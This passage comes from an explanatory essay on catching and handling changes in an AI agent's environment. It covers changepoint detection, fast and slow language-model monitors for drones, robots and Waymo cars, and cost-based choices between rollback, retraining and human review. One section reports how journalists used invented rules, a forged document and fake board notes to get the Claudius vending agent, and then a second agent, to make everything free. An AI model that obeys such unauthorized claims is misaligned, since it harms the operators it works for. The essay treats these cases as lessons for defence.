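Here fit(r) is the probability of the new observation given the data in a run of length r. The hazard, H, is the chance that a run ends at any given step, and corresponds to the 0.5% in the price example. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

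The calculation is simpler if the shop already knows what it is looking for. Suppose it grades 100 cases a day, expects changes about every 250 days (H = 0.4%), and wants to know whether the error rate has risen from 4% to 9%. A day with nine errors is about 11 times as likely at the higher rate. If the previous day's probability of a change was effectively zero, one such day raises it to only about 4%. Applied to the seven days of error counts in the earlier CUSUM example, the method gives:

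| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of a change so far | <0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 89% | 99% |

The method also estimates when the change began. By day 7, there is a 61% probability that it began on day 3, 22% for day 2 and 13% for day 4. The shop can check its change log for these dates. A harness update on day 3 would be a likely cause, but the shop couldn't distinguish its effect from that of a change in customers' requests on the same day using the error counts alone.

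Adams and MacKay demonstrated the full method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and on more than a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the readings shifted abruptly. The method assumes that observations within a run are independent and follow one fixed distribution. Weekly cycles in a shop's returns would violate this assumption, so the shop should first adjust for them.

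A single extreme reading can also look like the start of a new run. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to handle such readings. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) adapts it to data of differing quality, which could suit a shop with many verdicts from an LLM judge and a few from staff. *BLAST* (2025) adapts the method to images.

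### Fast alarms and slow interpretation

A statistical alarm can be fast, but it can't explain what it has found. A language model can interpret an unusual scene but may take too long. In 2024, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined the two in a drone:

1. The drone converts a description of what it sees into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from earlier, uneventful flights.
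2. If even the most similar earlier scenes are too different, an alarm calls a language model.
3. The language model decides whether the drone can carry on or should use one of its fallback plans, such as landing in a field.
4. While it waits, the drone follows a path that keeps all of those plans possible. This usually means slowing down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that did not account for the model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that searched for an escape route only after detecting danger succeeded 15% of the time.

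The language model was mainly useful for dismissing harmless anomalies. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the model correctly chose to let the drone land as planned. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning intervened in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. But it took almost 19 seconds per answer on the drone's hardware, so the drone used the faster GPT-3.5.

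*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a system that runs a fast and a slow monitor in parallel on a robot that repeatedly plans its next few movements. The fast monitor measures how much each new plan conflicts with the previous one, which reveals erratic behavior. The slow monitor uses a vision-language model to check video for whether the robot is making progress, which can reveal that it is consistently doing the wrong thing. In 20 real-world attempts to push a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

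One of Sentinel's simulated tests shows why an unfamiliar scene isn't proof of failure. A robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured only how unfamiliar the scene looked flagged all of those successes as failures. The preferred version of Sentinel's fast monitor flagged 7% of them.

The choice between the two designs depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the fast monitor catches 90% of problems and raises false alarms 5% of the time, while the slow one catches 90% and raises false alarms 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two designs compare as follows:

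| Design | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the fast alarm sounds and the slow monitor confirms it | 81% | 0.5% |
| Act if either monitor raises an alarm | 99% | 14.5% |

Later systems have mostly tried to reduce the delay. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ask the slow models in advance what could go wrong and where a drone could land. When an alarm sounds, checking whether a place is safe takes about 0.011 seconds and planning a route takes 1.3 seconds. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) compressed a vision-language model until it could answer in about half a second. Another form of compression reduced the share of hazards the model detected to 10.6%, so the monitor needs testing after every change.

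The division of labor has also spread beyond robots. *ReactVAU* (2026) runs a large video model only when a small one detects something unusual, and *TrajMind* (Wu, 2026) screens movement data constantly but runs diagnosis only on demand. Waymo's driverless taxis combine a fast model that processes sensor data with a slower vision-language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the slower model can prompt the car to turn around.

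*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating an unusual environment from a system error. A vision-language model processes part of a video and selects the action the car should take before it receives the outcome. The monitor then compares that action with what the car did. For example, a billboard showing a stop sign makes the scene unusual, but the car has made an error only if it brakes for the sign.

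On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was right 83.0% of the time, while a model that judged the whole video at once was right 74.5% of the time. It caught 77% of the mistakes, compared with 54%, though false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. In a version of the test with hand-marked decision times, it detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half of the answers took longer than 46.9 seconds, far too slow to prevent a crash.

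The refund shop can wait that long. Its fast monitor could flag unusual requests, and a language model could then read each one alongside the current policy and decide what the agent should have done. Hiding the agent's decision from the model until then would keep it from influencing the model's answer.

### False reports that the rules have changed

The calculations so far cover only accidental false reports, but someone who wants free goods will send a false report when it is useful. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal tested Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its newsroom. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a journalist invented a company rule, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius then cut every price to zero.

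Another journalist later showed Claudius a forged company document and fake notes of a board meeting. According to the Journal's article, republished by To Vima, Claudius passed the news to Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that acted as its chief executive. After some discussion, Seymour also accepted the news, and everything was free again. The agents' agreement was weak evidence because both relied on the same forgeries.

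Anthropic's stress testers designed the experiment to see what happens when an agent has autonomy, money and human colleagues, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic and its partner Andon suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its context window, the text it can consider at once, had filled up. The business had improved since an earlier phase, but Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

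Making an agent more suspicious of everything would not solve the problem, because the chatbots that denied real events made the opposite mistake. How much a report should count depends on who could have sent it. Suppose 5% of customers would mention a more generous return policy if it existed, and 4% would claim one even if it didn't. Such a claim multiplies the odds that the policy exists by only 1.25, which raises a 0.5% probability to about 0.6%.

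The shop should therefore keep its rules where only authorized staff can edit them, and the payment tool should check them there. Authentication doesn't protect against a stolen password or a staff mistake, so a change that makes everything free should also need a second person's approval.

### Choosing the cheapest response

Let p be the probability that a model-side fault caused the rise in errors, and assume for now that the only alternative is a real change in the environment. The shop has estimated what each response would cost, in hundreds of dollars:

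| Response | If the model side is at fault | If the environment changed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 10 | 50 | 50 − 40p |
| Retrain or update | 60 | 15 | 15 + 45p |
| Send cases to people | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The expected cost of a response is its cost under each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. For a rollback, that is 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p. Retraining is cheapest when p = 10%, with an expected cost of 19.5, and a rollback is cheapest when p = 80%, with an expected cost of 18. When p = 40%, retraining costs 33 and a rollback costs 34, so the shop should send the cases to people, which costs 25.

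Setting the costs equal gives the exact boundaries. Involving people costs the same as retraining at p = 10/45, or about 0.22, and the same as a rollback at p = 25/40, or about 0.63. Between those values, involving people is the cheapest choice. That range would narrow if staff time became more expensive, and would disappear if involving people cost about 33.5.

The same calculation shows how much another test is worth. Suppose the probability p of a model-side fault is 40%, and the fixed test inputs detect 90% of such faults with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they reveal a change, p rises to 92% and the shop should roll back. If they don't, p falls to 7% and it should retrain. The test lowers the expected cost from $2,500 to about $1,600, so it is worth up to $900, far more than it usually costs to run.

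Leaving out a possible cause can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the probabilities are 15% for a model-side fault, 25% for a data fault and 60% for a real change. If the shop lumps data faults together with real changes, retraining appears to be the cheapest option, with an expected cost of 21.75. But if retraining on faulty data costs 60, the expected cost is 33, and the shop should instead send the cases to people while it checks the data.

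### When too many cases need a person

The cost of 25 holds only if enough people are available. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day and that their requests formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

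In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the cars were blocking one another. Remote helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

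A real change can affect every case at once, so requests for help may surge just when the operator depends on them most. If the shop's staff can review 250 cases a day and the agent starts sending 400, the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 1,050 after a week, which is more than four days' work. Staff should look for a question that many cases share, answer it once and give the answer to the agent. Waymo did something similar after the power cut, when it began sending information about outages to its whole fleet.

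### Reversible steps and deadlines

The drone that slows down while a language model runs is taking a reversible step. The shop could similarly hold doubtful refunds for a day. It can still pay a valid refund tomorrow, but it may never recover one it shouldn't have paid. The shop could also send only cross-border cases to staff, or roll back the system for a random half of requests. The random split limits the damage if the rollback is a mistake, and it also produces evidence about the cause.

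Holding refunds becomes harmful if nobody decides when to stop. Sinha and colleagues set a maximum time for the language model's answer and plan the drone's path around it, but they leave open whether the drone could choose a fallback automatically if the answer arrives late. The shop should decide in advance what happens when a hold lasts too long, for example by having staff take over all held cases after 24 hours.

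The expected costs can help set the deadline. If the test with fixed inputs saves about $900 and the agent's extra mistakes cost $300 a day while the shop waits for the result, waiting is worthwhile for just under three days. If the test would take longer, the shop should send the cases to people now.

### Retraining on the agent's own errors

Retraining after a real change carries a risk, because the newest data may consist largely of the agent's own decisions. If 9% of those decisions are wrong and the shop uses them all as training examples, the new agent will learn the mistakes along with the right answers.

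Suppose the shop filters the decisions with an LLM judge that catches 90% of errors and accepts 95% of correct decisions. About 1% of the remaining examples will be wrong. But if the return period has changed and the judge still has the old policy, it will accept late refunds as often as correct decisions. If these make up five of the nine percentage points of error, about 5.6% of the remaining examples will be wrong, and most of those will teach the agent to follow the old rule.

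An earlier experiment, which shares two researchers with *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a similar problem in a model that keeps learning from the news. The model was only as safe as the judge that approved each claim. When it chose which claims to learn by how surprising they were, it learned nearly every lie. Surprise is a poor basis for deciding what to train on, though it is still a good reason to investigate a possible change.

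Waymo trains its driving model partly on its cars' own experience. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives to use as training examples. Waymo then tests the retrained model in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. However, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. They could share a flaw, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. A separate layer in the car also checks each planned path.

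The cases that staff decided during the investigation are a better source of examples for the refund agent, provided the staff used the current policy. Most of these cases are difficult, so the shop should add a random sample of ordinary ones. It should also keep the old version of the agent and test the new one on separate human-marked cases before letting it handle any payments.
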